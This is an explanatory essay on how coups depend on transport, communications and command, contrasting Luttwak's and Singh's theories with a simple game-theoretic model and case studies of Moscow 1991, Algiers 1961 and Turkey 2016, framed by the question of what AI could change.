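# How Coups Depend on Transport, Communications and Command, and What AI Could Change

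## What a coup is, and two explanations of why it succeeds

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting head of government. It is usually over in hours or days. Between 1950 and 2000, four in five countries in sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in Asia had at least one coup attempt, according to figures from the political scientist Naunihal Singh reported by the politics site Good Authority.

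Plotters have to do several things in a short time. They need to get armed people to the capital, or to wherever the ruler is, which takes vehicles or aircraft, fuel and open roads. Soldiers call this logistics. The plotters also have to get their message to the rest of the army and the public, if possible before the government can reach either and while blocking its attempts to do so. Then the people who receive the plotters' orders have to carry them out. This is a matter of command, which means both the authority to give orders and the channels through which they travel. Command can fail even when the transport and transmitters work.

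A coup can therefore break down in its transport, communications or command. A chokepoint is a single place, network, organisation or person that a side can control to decide whether the coup goes on. Scholars disagree about where the chokepoints lie, which has some bearing on what artificial intelligence could change. AI systems can plan movements, imitate a general's voice and carry out long tasks without supervision. How much these abilities would help a usurper, or a government defending itself, depends on which parts of carrying out or stopping a coup were already hard.

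### Where the definition draws its lines

The definition above follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They compared fourteen earlier sources on coups and found that the compilers had not all counted the same thing. They define a coup by who the target is, who acts, and how.

A coup must target the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet, but this does not count as a coup because Frondizi stayed in office. The plotters must belong to the state, though they need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win over the military. A definition limited to officers would exclude his attempt. Powell and Thyne worry that it would exclude failures in particular, since civilians in government often begin a coup and the army then decides how it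 ends. Foreign powers may help, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953, but they cannot be the main actors, so the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 was not a coup. The attempt must also be illegal, but it need not be violent.

Several other kinds of upheaval resemble coups. In a mutiny, soldiers or police defy their officers without trying to change the government; Powell and Thyne's example is a revolt of Nepalese police over poor food. In a popular uprising, the pressure comes from people outside the state, as when South Korean students rioted against President Rhee in 1960. A civil war is open fighting between parts of the armed forces or of the population. It can grow out of a coup that goes wrong, but most coups are bloodless. Counting these other events as coups distorts the statistics. Powell and Thyne checked 2,141 possible coups that earlier sources listed between 1950 and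 2006 and rejected about 800 of them, including 153 cases of insurgent fighting and 43 popular protests.

They also rejected 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office tries to take powers that the constitution denies him. Self-coups are left out mostly by convention. In *A Coup At the Capitol?*, Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) trace the word "coup" back to the French writer Gabriel Naudé, who used it in 1639 for bold and lawless acts by princes. People began to use it for acts against rulers as well only after the French Revolution. Every modern definition in their survey that they weigh against the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 requires the target to be the incumbent, but the attackers were the incumbent's supporters. Powell and colleagues concede that narrow definitions lead researchers to neglect events that only just miss inclusion.

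The line between the two matters less for understanding what a seizure of power depends on than for compiling a dataset. A president who sends troops to shut a parliament also needs them to arrive and obey him. His advantage is that he starts with the legal right to give them orders, which ordinary plotters have to do without or fake.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days, a number they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require knowing what they wanted, and nearly all coup leaders claim to want democracy. Singh similarly defines a successful coup as one that displaces the government for a week and puts a substantively different one in its place, in a passage quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016).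 Powell and Thyne still use the seven-day rule. When they added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their data, they left the outcome to be coded within the week.

Lists of coups omit plots that never came into the open, partly because governments like to invent plots as a pretext for repression. Leaving them out is sensible, but it means that the data contain only plots that led to an attempt. If some chokepoint reliably stops plotters at the planning stage, it will not appear in the data.

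### Luttwak: a small operation against a large machine

The best-known account of how coups work is *Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 1968), a mock manual by the Romanian-born strategist Edward Luttwak. In a study of how rulers protect themselves against coups, Quinlivan (1999) credited the book with influencing nearly everyone who thinks about the subject. After Morocco's defence minister, Mohammad Oufkir, failed to have King Hassan II shot down in 1972, searchers found an annotated and bloodstained copy on Oufkir's desk.

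Luttwak argues that a modern state's bureaucracy is too large to work by discussion, so it divides its work among departments, each with a chain of command and fixed procedures. If an order comes from the right source at the right level, the people below carry it out. This is most true of armies and police forces, which train their members to behave that way. To that extent the state works like a machine, and someone who controls a few parts can control the rest. Luttwak therefore defines a coup as a small group infiltrating a critical part of the state and using it to cut the government off from the rest.

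The rest of Luttwak's theory follows from how weak the plotters are when they begin. They do not command the whole army, and they cannot recruit the public without giving themselves away. But they can hope to finish before the rest of the state, which is much larger, works out what is happening. Luttwak therefore stresses secrecy beforehand, speed on the day, and a short list of places and people to target in the capital. Fortune (2021), summarising him, described successful coups as quick and armed, with the plotters removing opposing leaders, taking over the media and restricting movement. Such a coup, like a raid, succeeds if the planning is good and the timing holds, and transport is one of the main things that can go wrong.

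Luttwak qualifies his theory in two ways that make it less mechanical than its reputation suggests. He writes that a coup is very difficult in the most developed states, where officials and soldiers judge for themselves which orders are proper. In the preface to the 2016 edition, he also describes guns as an aid to persuasion and adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much, which makes a coup unlike an ordinary battle.

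The same preface describes how rulers have responded. Measures a ruler takes to make a coup harder are called coup-proofing. Luttwak thinks the most important kind is keeping several armed forces that do not answer to one another, such as a regular army and a presidential guard strong enough to resist it. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Luttwak uses South Korea to show what can happen without it. In October 1977, at American urging, the country merged the security services of its army, navy and air force into one command to respond better to North Korean raids. When the president was assassinated two years later, Chun Doo Hwan, the two-star general in charge of the merged command, arrested the army's chief of staff and went on to make himself president. Luttwak believes that three rival services would have stopped him, which is a claim about command and has little to do with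 transport or communications.

Luttwak thinks his first edition is out of date in one respect. He wrote in 2016 that plotters can no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even a very small country may now have a dozen broadcasters, and broadcasting of any kind matters less when people get their news through social media. He treats this as one of a few technical changes that leave the essence of the coup the same, but whether the change is that minor depends on what seizing the station did for the plotters.

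### Singh: officers join the side they expect to win

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) gives the radio station a much larger role. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh objects to the battle theory because the two sides in a coup belong to the same army and hope to run the same country afterwards, so neither wants to wreck it. When things turn against one side, its members generally give up or run away. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh interviewed many officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and they told him that commanders did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or have them shoot at fellow soldiers.

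A third view is that a coup resembles an election in which officers are the voters. Each side tries to persuade the undecided that it is in the right, and the more popular side wins. Orbach heard a historian of Nazi Germany call the July 1944 plot against Hitler the country's last ballot, held among the generals. Singh rejects this view as well, and his main evidence is again what officers told him. Most said that their political opinions had little to do with the side they took, and that they joined whoever was likely to win in order to look after themselves and their soldiers.

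If this is right, a coup is what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. As CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* explains, you should drive on whichever side everyone else does. Both arrangements are stable, and the roads and cars don't determine which one a country has. Singh's model is a variant in which the players prefer different outcomes but want above all to choose the same one. An officer may dislike the plotters and join them anyway, because being on the losing side, or splitting the army, would be worse.

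Plotters therefore need officers to believe that the matter is settled. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of the book of the same name. The plotters claim that most of the army is already with them, and if enough officers believe the claim, it becomes true. On this theory, a speech about corruption or the national honour wastes airtime. Singh said in a newspaper interview, quoted by the Kellogg Institute, that plotters should say "We've already won."

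### The officer's choice in numbers

Suppose an officer must either join a coup or stay loyal. If he joins, he gains G, perhaps a promotion, if the coup wins, and loses P, the punishment, if it fails. If he stays loyal, he loses D for having backed the old government if the coup wins, and nothing changes for him if it fails. Let s be the probability he gives to the coup's success.

Joining is then worth sG − (1 − s)P to him on average, and staying loyal is worth −sD. He does better by joining when

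sG − (1 − s)P > −sD, which rearranges to s > P / (G + P + D).

If G = 2, P = 6 and D = 4, the threshold is 6/12, or 0.5, so he joins if he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed. His opinion of the plotters affects the threshold only through G, the smallest of the three numbers.

At s = 0.6, joining is worth −1.2 and staying loyal −2.4, so the officer joins even though he would much rather nobody had started a coup. With these numbers, joining has a positive value only when s is above 0.75. When s is between 0.5 and 0.75, the plotters gain the support of officers who wish the coup had never started, so a coup can succeed even if hardly anyone in the army wants it.

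The threshold depends on the stakes. In his 2016 edition, Luttwak added corruption as a cause of coups he had overlooked, because a colonel who takes over a corrupt state can become enormously rich. Raising G from 2 to 6 lowers the threshold to 0.375. Courts that reliably punish failed plotters raise the threshold, to two thirds if P increases from 6 to 12.

This takes s as given, but s depends on what the other officers do. Suppose there are ten units of equal strength, each with one commander, and the coup wins if at least six join. If all ten join, no commander has reason to back out, because the coup would still win with nine and he would lose 4 instead of gaining 2. If none joins, no commander has reason to start, because one unit alone fails and he would lose 6. Any split between these is unstable. For example, the three commanders outside a coup of seven units would want to join, while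 those in a coup of three would want to withdraw. The same ten commanders, with the same weapons and opinions, can therefore end up either all joining or all staying out.

Small differences in expectation decide which. A commander who joins needs at least five of the other nine to join as well. If he thinks that each of them, independently, is 40 per cent likely to do so, the coup's chance of success is about 27 per cent, well short of his threshold. At 60 per cent each, it is about 73 per cent, and he joins. (The formula treats one officer as too small to affect the result, which is only roughly true of one in ten. Allowing for his own weight does not change either answer.)

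Now suppose the plotters send each of the ten commanders a private message that the army has risen, and each would act on it if he thought the rest would. Each commander knows that he has the message, but not who else has it. If he guesses that each of the others is only 40 per cent likely to have received it and to act on it, he does not act. The other nine reason the same way, so the coup fails even though all ten received the message. Adding "I have told the others too" does not help much, because each commander would have to believe the plotters and assume that the others believed them as well.

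A national broadcast solves this problem. Each commander hears it, knows that the others hear it, knows that they know he hears it, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge, an idea Singh takes partly from the political scientist Michael Chwe. Singh said in an interview, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*, that the important thing about a broadcast is that everyone hears it at the same time. He was talking about Venezuela in 2019, where the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to rise in a video posted on Twitter at dawn. A commander who saw it could not tell how many colleagues had, and could reasonably suppose that few would risk letting military intelligence see them following Guaidó. Singh told GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed* that even a viral tweet reaches only about 2 per cent of the population, over five days.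 It also did not help that the soldiers standing behind Guaidó were of low rank.

This gives Luttwak's remark about the radio station a different meaning. If the point of seizing the station was to silence the government, doing so is nearly useless now that there are a dozen stations and a million phones. But if the station was useful because every officer knew that every other officer was listening, plotters have lost a way to create that shared knowledge, and it is not obvious that social media give them another.

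### Objections to Singh

Some cases fit the broadcast theory poorly. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized the state broadcaster and read out their statement, but the coup failed after President Erdoğan appeared on television by video call. Beth Rabinowitz, the reviewer in The Strategy Bridge, counts this against Singh, though she acknowledges that he always cared about the content of the message as well as who controls the transmitter. The theory risks becoming impossible to disprove, because if a coup with a broadcast fails, one can always decide afterwards that the broadcast was a poor one. Rabinowitz also points to a 1967 attempt in Ghana that Singh uses to support his theory. By his own account, it failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, and they seem to have acted out of loyalty, whatever they had heard on the radio.

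Orbach objects that an explanation of coups cannot leave out beliefs about politics. In July 1944 the plotters in Berlin told everyone that the whole army was with them, as Singh would have advised. This worked for an afternoon, but once Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters began to desert. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided generals were leaning their way until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The army regarded him as divine, so no officer could defy the order.

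These cases seem to count more against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter than against the coordination game. A German officer in 1944 had reason to stay out of the plot even if he did not admire Hitler, as long as he believed that other officers' soldiers did and would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived. Ideology then works as a shared expectation about what everyone else will do, and it limits which announcements people will find credible. The coordination game still needs amending, because two equally good broadcasts can have opposite results in different countries.

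Singh finds that coups by senior officers succeed more often, and attributes this to their greater credibility. Sutton objects that generals also command more troops than captains do, so the battle theory would predict the same result. A coup that failed even though its leaders had both senior rank and the stronger force would help distinguish the two theories.

### Moscow, August 1991

The attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev comes close. On 19 August 1991, the day before the planned signing of a treaty that would have loosened the Soviet Union, an eight-man emergency committee announced that it was taking over the country. Its members included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the heads of the KGB and the interior ministry. Their transport worked. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), Yazov briefed the high command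 the day before the announcement, there is no evidence that any general refused his orders, and tanks from two divisions drove into Moscow as instructed. Paratroopers surrounded the state television centre at dawn. The coup was over by 21 August, and Powell and Thyne record it as a failure.

The committee held state television without fully controlling it. Bonnell and Freidin (1993) found in *Televorot* that the committee had banned the Russian republic's stations, but some kept transmitting from inside the White House, the parliament building where the republic's president, Boris Yeltsin, was leading the resistance. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Leningrad's reformist television channel was still on the air on the second day. The committee's press conference went out live, quite possibly without its members knowing, and viewers watched reporters mock them. Then the main evening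 news, *Vremia*, which typically reached about 150 million people, showed Yeltsin standing on a tank and reported his appeal to resist. Everyone received this message at once and knew that everyone else had too, as Singh's theory requires, but it showed that the outcome was still open. A Russian news anchor recalled in The Moscow Times (2018) that the military and political elite shifted their loyalty to Yeltsin once they had seen the putsch crumbling on official television.

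A follower of Luttwak can fairly reply that the plotters were incompetent. The Spectator's *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* recounts that they had a list of 50 people to arrest, caught none of them, and left Yeltsin with a working telephone. History Today's *Revolution in the air* also attributes their failure to control the coverage to a lack of planning. The Moscow case cannot settle whether they lost through bad execution or through failing to look like winners, because they did both. It does count heavily against the idea that the stronger side wins, since the committee had far more force in the city than Yeltsin. Singh's explanation is that Yeltsin's camp persuaded people that officers were deserting the committee in large numbers. The Institute for National Strategic Studies agrees that few troops actually changed sides, but thinks the size of the crowd around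 the White House, and the bloodshed an assault would have meant, stopped Yazov. That fits badly with Singh's view that street protest seldom matters, but better with the officer's calculation. If the prospect of firing on civilians turns the gain from winning, G = 2, into a loss of 2, the threshold for joining rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Command failed in the end, though accounts differ on the last hours. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* says the KGB's Alpha commandos refused to storm the building, while the institute's version says Yazov halted the troops during the night of 20 August, before anyone had to refuse. In both accounts, commanders who had sent tanks into Moscow were unwilling to use them. According to The Moscow Times (2011), they had a particular reason for caution. The army had taken the blame for earlier deployments against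 civilians. One officer said he had received his orders for those deployments only by telephone, and the committee would not put its orders in writing either.

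## Algiers, 1961: air transport and transistor radios

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers with some of the best soldiers in the French army. Unlike the Soviet committee of 1991, which had tanks in the capital, they were about 1,300 kilometres from the government they were defying, across the Mediterranean in Paris. Their revolt lasted from 21 to 26 April. A popular account credits its defeat to the transistor radio, on which conscripts in Algeria heard President Charles de Gaulle forbid them to obey the rebels.

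Since 1954, France had been fighting the National Liberation Front (FLN), which wanted Algerian independence. In January 1961 three quarters of voters in a referendum approved self-determination for Algeria, and on 11 April de Gaulle said that France would accept Algeria's departure calmly. Many career officers and most European settlers saw this as a betrayal. *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse, 2021) therefore treats the revolt as a conflict among the French.

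A group of colonels probably started the plot and recruited generals for their greater prestige, according to Rynja's thesis for Erasmus University Rotterdam, which draws on Vaïsse and on Alistair Horne's *A Savage War of Peace*. The colonels' first choice, Jacques Massu, turned them down. Maurice Challe, a popular former commander-in-chief in Algeria, agreed after de Gaulle's April speech. Edmond Jouhaud, André Zeller and Raoul Salan joined him, though much of the army distrusted Salan.

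It is not clear that the rebels meant to overthrow anyone. Challe told the crew who flew him to Algiers that he wanted to end the war quickly and hand de Gaulle a pacified Algeria. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1961) of 24 April relayed reports that the leaders wanted only to change de Gaulle's policy, but would install a right-wing government if they had to depose him. That evening, according to the Reuters dispatch in Papers Past's *Algiers Revolt Collapses*, Challe promised a crowd that he would fight to the death to overthrow the president. If the rebels had meant to stop at Algeria, the revolt would have been closer to a very large mutiny than to a coup.

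### One night in Algiers

The 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment, about 1,000 men of the Foreign Legion, took Algiers. Its commander was on leave, and Challe won over the acting commander, Hélie de Saint Marc, only on 21 April, the day before the seizure. Saint Marc agreed on the condition that there be no needless violence.

According to a report by Switzerland's consul in Algiers, printed in Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007), the intelligence service predicted that day that a coup would come overnight, but most senior officials did not take the warning seriously enough. When a general telephoned about the rumours, Saint Marc assured him that no vehicle had moved. Saint Marc's column then drove around the roadblocks. General Fernand Gambiez, the serving commander-in-chief, went out to stop it in person, and the paratroopers told him that he no longer counted now that Challe and Zeller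 had arrived. They took Gambiez prisoner and followed Challe, who had no legal right to give them orders.

By morning the regiment held the radio and television station and, according to TIME's *Algeria* (1961), the post office, police and government offices. It had also captured a visiting minister and Jean Morin, the government's chief representative in Algeria. At seven o'clock the station, which the rebels had renamed Radio France, announced that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara.

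This is the kind of announcement Singh recommends, and it was untrue. According to the CIA, even the units the rebels listed as supporters made up only about a quarter of the army's strength in Algeria, although they included nearly all the units that did the fighting. The paratroopers had also neglected to cut the telephones at Morin's palace. Morin rang Paris, then his deputies in the other provinces and Admiral Querville, the naval commander, who said he was staying loyal.

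### The way to Paris

The generals next needed the rest of Algeria and a way to put pressure on Paris. In the plan's second phase, paratroopers would land on airfields in mainland France, and supporters there would join them. This was credible because in 1958 paratroopers from Algeria had taken Corsica by air without resistance, and their commanders had prepared a landing at Paris. The Fourth Republic gave way to de Gaulle before they needed to carry it out.

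It is uncertain how many aircraft the rebels could have used in 1961. On 24 April the CIA judged that Algeria "probably" had enough air transport for a landing, and reported an estimate by General André Puget, the acting chief of staff, that 5,000 men could take the key ministries. The same day, the agency's director sent President Kennedy an attachment headed "Military Air Transport Available", but the US Department of State's *Historical Documents* mention it without printing it. If each aircraft carried 40 men, a force of 5,000 would have needed 125 transports, or fewer making several trips.

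The rebels then lost many of the aircraft. On 25 April, according to the Reuters dispatch, a stream of air force planes left for France, including 18 transports in a single flight. On the same assumption, those 18 could have carried 720 men, about a seventh of Puget's force. According to Swarthmore College's database of nonviolent campaigns, more than half of the transport and fighter planes in Algeria left, and other pilots pretended to have mechanical faults. The proportion deserves some caution because the account draws partly on Gene Sharp, a leading advocate of nonviolent resistance.

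It isn't clear whether General Bigot, the air force commander in Algeria, joined the revolt. The CIA thought he had, while Rynja writes that he refused the generals' orders. A 1982 law restored him to the army along with Salan and Jouhaud, which suggests that the French state had counted him among the rebels. If he did join, many of his pilots did not follow him. The shortage of aircraft was therefore largely a failure of command, because the planes were within reach but the pilots would not cooperate.

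This does not explain why no landing took place before 25 April. The plot had already collapsed in Paris. On 22 April the authorities there arrested General Jacques Faure, six other officers and several civilians. According to a chronology in the Marxists Internet Archive's *History Archive*, 2,000 armed supporters gathered in the forest of Orléans and 400 more at Rambouillet, then went home because nobody sent them orders. An anarchist editorial republished by La Presse Anarchiste (2013) argued that simultaneous action in Paris and Algiers would certainly have succeeded if the government had not known of the plan. "Certainly" is too strong, but Puget expected neither the army nor the police in France to oppose a landing, and the CIA also doubted that they would.

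The government concentrated on the airfields. It banned flights and landings around Paris on 22 April. Over the following nights, it had obstacles put on the runways, and people stood ready to block them with vehicles. Tanks guarded the National Assembly. The precautions eased during the day. The CIA's memorandum to Kennedy, *The Situation in France and Algeria* (1961), reported on 24 April that crews were clearing the airport barricades and that commercial flights had resumed.

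The Interior Ministry also announced that it was arming civilian volunteers. The CIA thought the talk of an imminent attack served mainly to rally the public and show the army how many people supported de Gaulle. That show of support would have helped even if no aircraft came, because officers in Algeria were trying to work out who would win.

### What the troops could hear

The rebels controlled the official channels out of Algiers. The Swiss consul found that he could not telephone, telegraph or post anything abroad, and the American consul general told a deputy who had come to justify the coup that he had no means of telling Washington about it. But the rebels could not stop broadcasts from coming in, and the Swiss consul learned from a station in mainland France that they had taken Algiers.

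The gendarmerie, France's military police force, had prepared a radio link in the other direction, from Algeria to Paris. Mouillé (2016) was then a captain on its staff in Constantine, the main city of eastern Algeria. In *Alger ne répond plus*, he recalls that he and his colonel, expecting a revolt, had hidden powerful radio sets in the attic of a barracks ten kilometres away, using frequencies the army did not know. He says this was the government's only reliable link with Algeria throughout the putsch. Morin's telephone calls show that there were other links in the first hours, but Paris still needed the information. On 23 April a member of the prime minister's staff believed that only two enclaves near Oran, in the west, remained outside rebel control. But a banker returning from Oran two days later gave the Swiss consul the impression that most of the west beyond the city had never joined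 the revolt.

De Gaulle spoke at 8 p.m. on 23 April, in his old general's uniform. He mocked the coup's leaders as a "quartet of retired generals", announced that he was assuming emergency powers, and forbade every Frenchman, "and first of all any soldier", to carry out their orders. By then the rebels had held Radio Algiers for a day and a half.

Conscripts could hear de Gaulle's speech because they had recently acquired transistor radios. Brazzoduro's *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie* explains that older sets were heavy and fragile, whereas a transistor radio ran for up to six months on torch batteries. Sales in France boomed in 1959 and 1960. Soldiers pooled their money to buy sets and listened in the kitchens, and the army's newspaper for the troops carried special offers on radios. Most conscripts preferred stations that broadcast from outside France to the official one in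 Algiers. One of these, Radio Monte-Carlo, repeated the speech every hour. The generals also addressed the conscripts, promising them a shorter term of service.

Both sides could therefore broadcast, and neither could stop the other's broadcasts. A conscript who heard de Gaulle's order knew that the men beside him had heard it too, and could assume that men in other barracks had as well.

### Refusing and waiting

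Mouillé asked gendarmerie companies across his region to mark each army unit red if it had joined the putsch and blue if it was loyal. The Foreign Legion and the paratroopers were all red. In the other units the officers were split and the troops were openly hostile to the revolt. Several regiments whose commanders had promised support took no active part in the coup, presumably because the men would not move.

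According to Choose Democracy's *Case Study*, most ordinary soldiers stayed in barracks when the rebels told them to mobilise, and some set up committees to run their units. Mid-level officers deliberately lost the rebels' orders or slowed the rebels' transport and messages. Some conscripts locked up officers who had joined the rebels. Choose Democracy, like Swarthmore, promotes this kind of resistance, but Mouillé, who had no such purpose, also describes troops hostile to the rebels.

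Many senior officers waited before taking sides. According to Mouillé, the gendarmerie commands in Algiers and Oran waited to see which side would win and stopped reporting to Paris. The commander in Algiers later lost his post for this. On 24 April the CIA told Kennedy that large parts of the army, in France as well as Algeria, had not fully declared themselves, and that it saw no sign that they would fight the Legion and the paratroopers. Civilian officials were similarly cautious. The deputy governor of the Bank of Algeria told the Swiss consul that those still at liberty would work only if someone with more authority took responsibility.

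An officer who thought a rebel victory unlikely could wait, and so avoid both joining the rebels and openly opposing men who might still win. But the rebel generals needed people to commit themselves. The Belgian consul reported that a general who had met Challe and Jouhaud was astonished by how little they had planned, and thought their only hope was that the movement would spread by itself.

The revolt did not spread far enough to succeed. On the evening of 24 April the generals still drew a large crowd in central Algiers, which Reuters put at 100,000 and several consuls at no more than 20,000. On 25 April de Gaulle ordered loyal troops to fire if necessary, and a warship fired warning shots at paratroopers trying to enter the naval base at Mers-el-Kébir. Army units declared for de Gaulle throughout the day, and Oran and Constantine returned to government control.

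Gendarmes in armoured cars entered Algiers that night. When Challe tried to address the crowd from a balcony, the microphones did not work. The government retook the radio station shortly before midnight. Challe flew to Paris and surrendered the next day, as The Michigan Daily's *French Imprison Leader Of Algerian Insurrection* (1961) reported. Counts of the dead range from one to seven.

### How much the radios explain

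De Gaulle's information minister, Louis Terrenoire, called the outcome a "victory of transistors". Mitsuishi likewise writes in *ドゴール「トランジスターの勝利」* that de Gaulle quickly broke the putsch with the radio and passive resistance, and praises the move with a line from Frederick Forsyth's thriller *The Day of the Jackal*. Brazzoduro thinks Terrenoire's phrase excessive but accepts that it captures how new the radios were and how serious the crisis was.

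Shortages cannot have done much in four days. Zeller had calculated that Algeria held enough money and equipment for three months, while a French official quoted by the CIA estimated that it could last 15 days under a blockade. The bank's deputy governor expected trouble sooner. Algeria had no refinery, so he thought petrol would soon run out, followed shortly by medicines and milk. He was prepared to print banknotes to keep businesses going. The revolt ended before any of these limits was reached. At most, the prospect of a blockade gave officials and officers another reason to expect defeat.

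The rebels' aims probably mattered more. Challe was planning for several months of fighting in Algeria, and he hoped to present the president with a pacified province rather than replace him, so he had less reason to hurry to Paris. These limited aims help explain why the generals left their supporters in France without orders and put so little effort into a landing while they still had the aircraft, but not why so much of the army in Algeria held back.

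The best evidence suggests that the revolt failed because conscripts already opposed it and their officers were cautious. Conscripts did not want to stay in Algeria, which Mouillé lists among the reasons the generals failed. The navy mostly stayed loyal, and Querville gave Morin his answer before de Gaulle had spoken. When de Gaulle spoke, the rebels had been broadcasting from the Algiers station for 37 hours, and most of the army had still not joined them. He told men who already disliked the revolt that they could lawfully refuse, a point also made in the anarchist editorial. His speech reached them all at once, which probably hastened the shift from scattered reluctance to open refusal. The timing cannot prove this, because a one-hour general strike in France, the flight of the aircraft and the order to fire all came between the speech and the collapse.

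The Foreign Legion is a rough comparison. Its men were volunteers serving under officers committed to keeping Algeria French. They could hear the same radio stations, but the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment stayed with Challe until the last night.

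## Turkey, 2016: tanks, television and mobile phones

On the night of 15 July 2016, Turkish officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Unlike the French rebels of 1961, who had to cross the Mediterranean to reach the government they opposed, they already had troops in the capital, Ankara, and in Istanbul, the largest city. Within a few hours they had tanks on the bridges over the Bosphorus, jets in the air and a newsreader on state television reading out their declaration, but by the next morning the coup had failed.

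The Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Judgment in the Application of Aydın Yavuz and Others* (2017) gives the general staff's first count of the forces involved: 8,000 personnel, 246 armoured vehicles (74 of them tanks), 35 aircraft and 37 helicopters. By the court's figures, 250 people died resisting the coup, 183 of them civilians. The prime minister announced that 36 plotters had also died.

The government blames the coup attempt on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric based in the United States who had once been Erdoğan's ally. Gülen denied the accusation. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, think that officers' confessions and other evidence appear to incriminate his movement, but they call the question hotly disputed. Most of what is known about the planning comes from indictments and from officers in custody, where Amnesty International reported beatings and torture. The plotters'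 WhatsApp messages are better evidence because they were written during the night of the coup attempt. *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (@trbrtc and @hasavrat, 2016) gives them in English, based on a video of one plotter's phone and photographs supplied by the broadcaster Al Jazeera Türk. The messages deal mainly with Istanbul and the nearby province of Sakarya.

### From tip-off to surrender

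According to the indictments, the plotters meant to start at 3 a.m. on 16 July. On the afternoon of the 15th, an army aviation officer told the national intelligence agency about a plan to abduct its director. General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, told prosecutors that he heard of the warning between 5 and 6 p.m. (Amsterdam 2016, *Translated Testimony of Gen. Hulusi Akar*). Akar ordered all military aircraft in Turkey to land and sent a general to stop an armoured division near the capital from leaving its barracks. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, an exile outlet that disputes much of the official account, points out that neither Akar nor the intelligence director warned Erdoğan or the prime minister.

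The plotters learned that the authorities were on to them and brought the start forward to about 8:30 p.m. on a Friday. Around 9 p.m. a group of officers, including his aide, took Akar prisoner in his office. At 9:15 a major in Istanbul set up the WhatsApp group. Half an hour later, soldiers had stopped traffic on the first Bosphorus bridge, and by 10:44 the plotters held the main entrance of Atatürk Airport and the state broadcaster's radio station.

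Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım went on a news channel at about 11 p.m. and called the events an uprising. At 12:05 a.m. soldiers forced Tijen Karaş, a newsreader at the state broadcaster TRT, to read a declaration from a "Peace at Home Council" that claimed to have taken control of the country. At 12:26, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Erdoğan appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by video call from a mobile phone and asked people to go out into the squares and to the airport. Turkey's directorate of religious affairs told the imams of more than 86,000 mosques to recite the sela, a prayer that usually announces a funeral, and most did so over loudspeakers. Thousands of people filled the streets.

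The plotters used planes and helicopters to attack parliament, the police and the intelligence agency. Soldiers raided Erdoğan's hotel in the resort of Marmaris, but he had just left. At 1:26 a.m. a crowd in Sakarya overran the soldiers at the governor's office, and at 3:21 a.m. soldiers forced CNN Türk off the air. The organiser of the WhatsApp group eventually told its members to surrender or flee. The soldiers on the first bridge gave up at around 6:40 a.m. Akar was being held at Akıncı, the air base near Ankara from which the plotters ran the coup. His captors let him telephone the prime minister at about 9 a.m. and then had him flown back to the capital.

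### Traffic, trucks and tankers

The plotters were worried about traffic before they met any resistance. At 9:34 p.m. the group's organiser, Major Murat Çelebioğlu, asked whether two brigades were stuck in traffic, and learned that at least one had not yet set off. Closing the bridges then made the jams worse. One officer warned that reinforcements would not get through unless the soldiers let cars off the bridge. At 10:39 Çelebioğlu suggested reopening both bridges and telling everyone to go home.

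The plotters' opponents deliberately exploited the same problem. Soldiers on the first bridge heard on a captured police radio that buses and trucks were going to block the roads. Esen and Gumuscu describe local authorities parking construction machinery across the gates of military bases, first in the western city of Uşak and then elsewhere. Councils in Istanbul sent out 6,000 trucks and earthmovers. An association of equipment manufacturers took credit for 20,000 machines across the country, but it may have exaggerated, since it gave that figure after the government had won. At the Mamak base in Ankara, thousands of people stood in front of the gate, and the tanks never came out.

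Helicopters could fly over the traffic, but they carried few men. One took 22 students from military schools to reinforce the soldiers outside Istanbul's police headquarters. The students landed near a large crowd and never found the unit they had come to help. Elsewhere in the city, a colonel reported 3,000 to 4,000 people around the local office of Erdoğan's party, the AKP.

The plotters did much better in the air. The first planes to take off that night were tanker aircraft from the İncirlik base in southern Turkey, which refuel fighters in flight, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *July 15 and İncirlik Air Base (1)*. The second left at 9:47 p.m., well after Akar had ordered all aircraft to land. According to a defence ministry report quoted by the pro-government Daily Sabah (2017), the crews ignored radio orders to turn back or be attacked. TRT World's *F-16s were aerially refueled 20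 times during the failed coup* counts three tankers, while Hürriyet Daily News gives eight refuellings for the first two. On either count, the plotters could keep jets over the cities until morning.

This was possible because the İncirlik base commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, was on the plotters' side. According to Yeni Şafak, another pro-government newspaper, he was in the control tower when an order came for the F-16s at his base to take off against the coup, and he did not pass it on. In Algiers in 1961, by contrast, many pilots flew their aircraft out of the rebels' reach.

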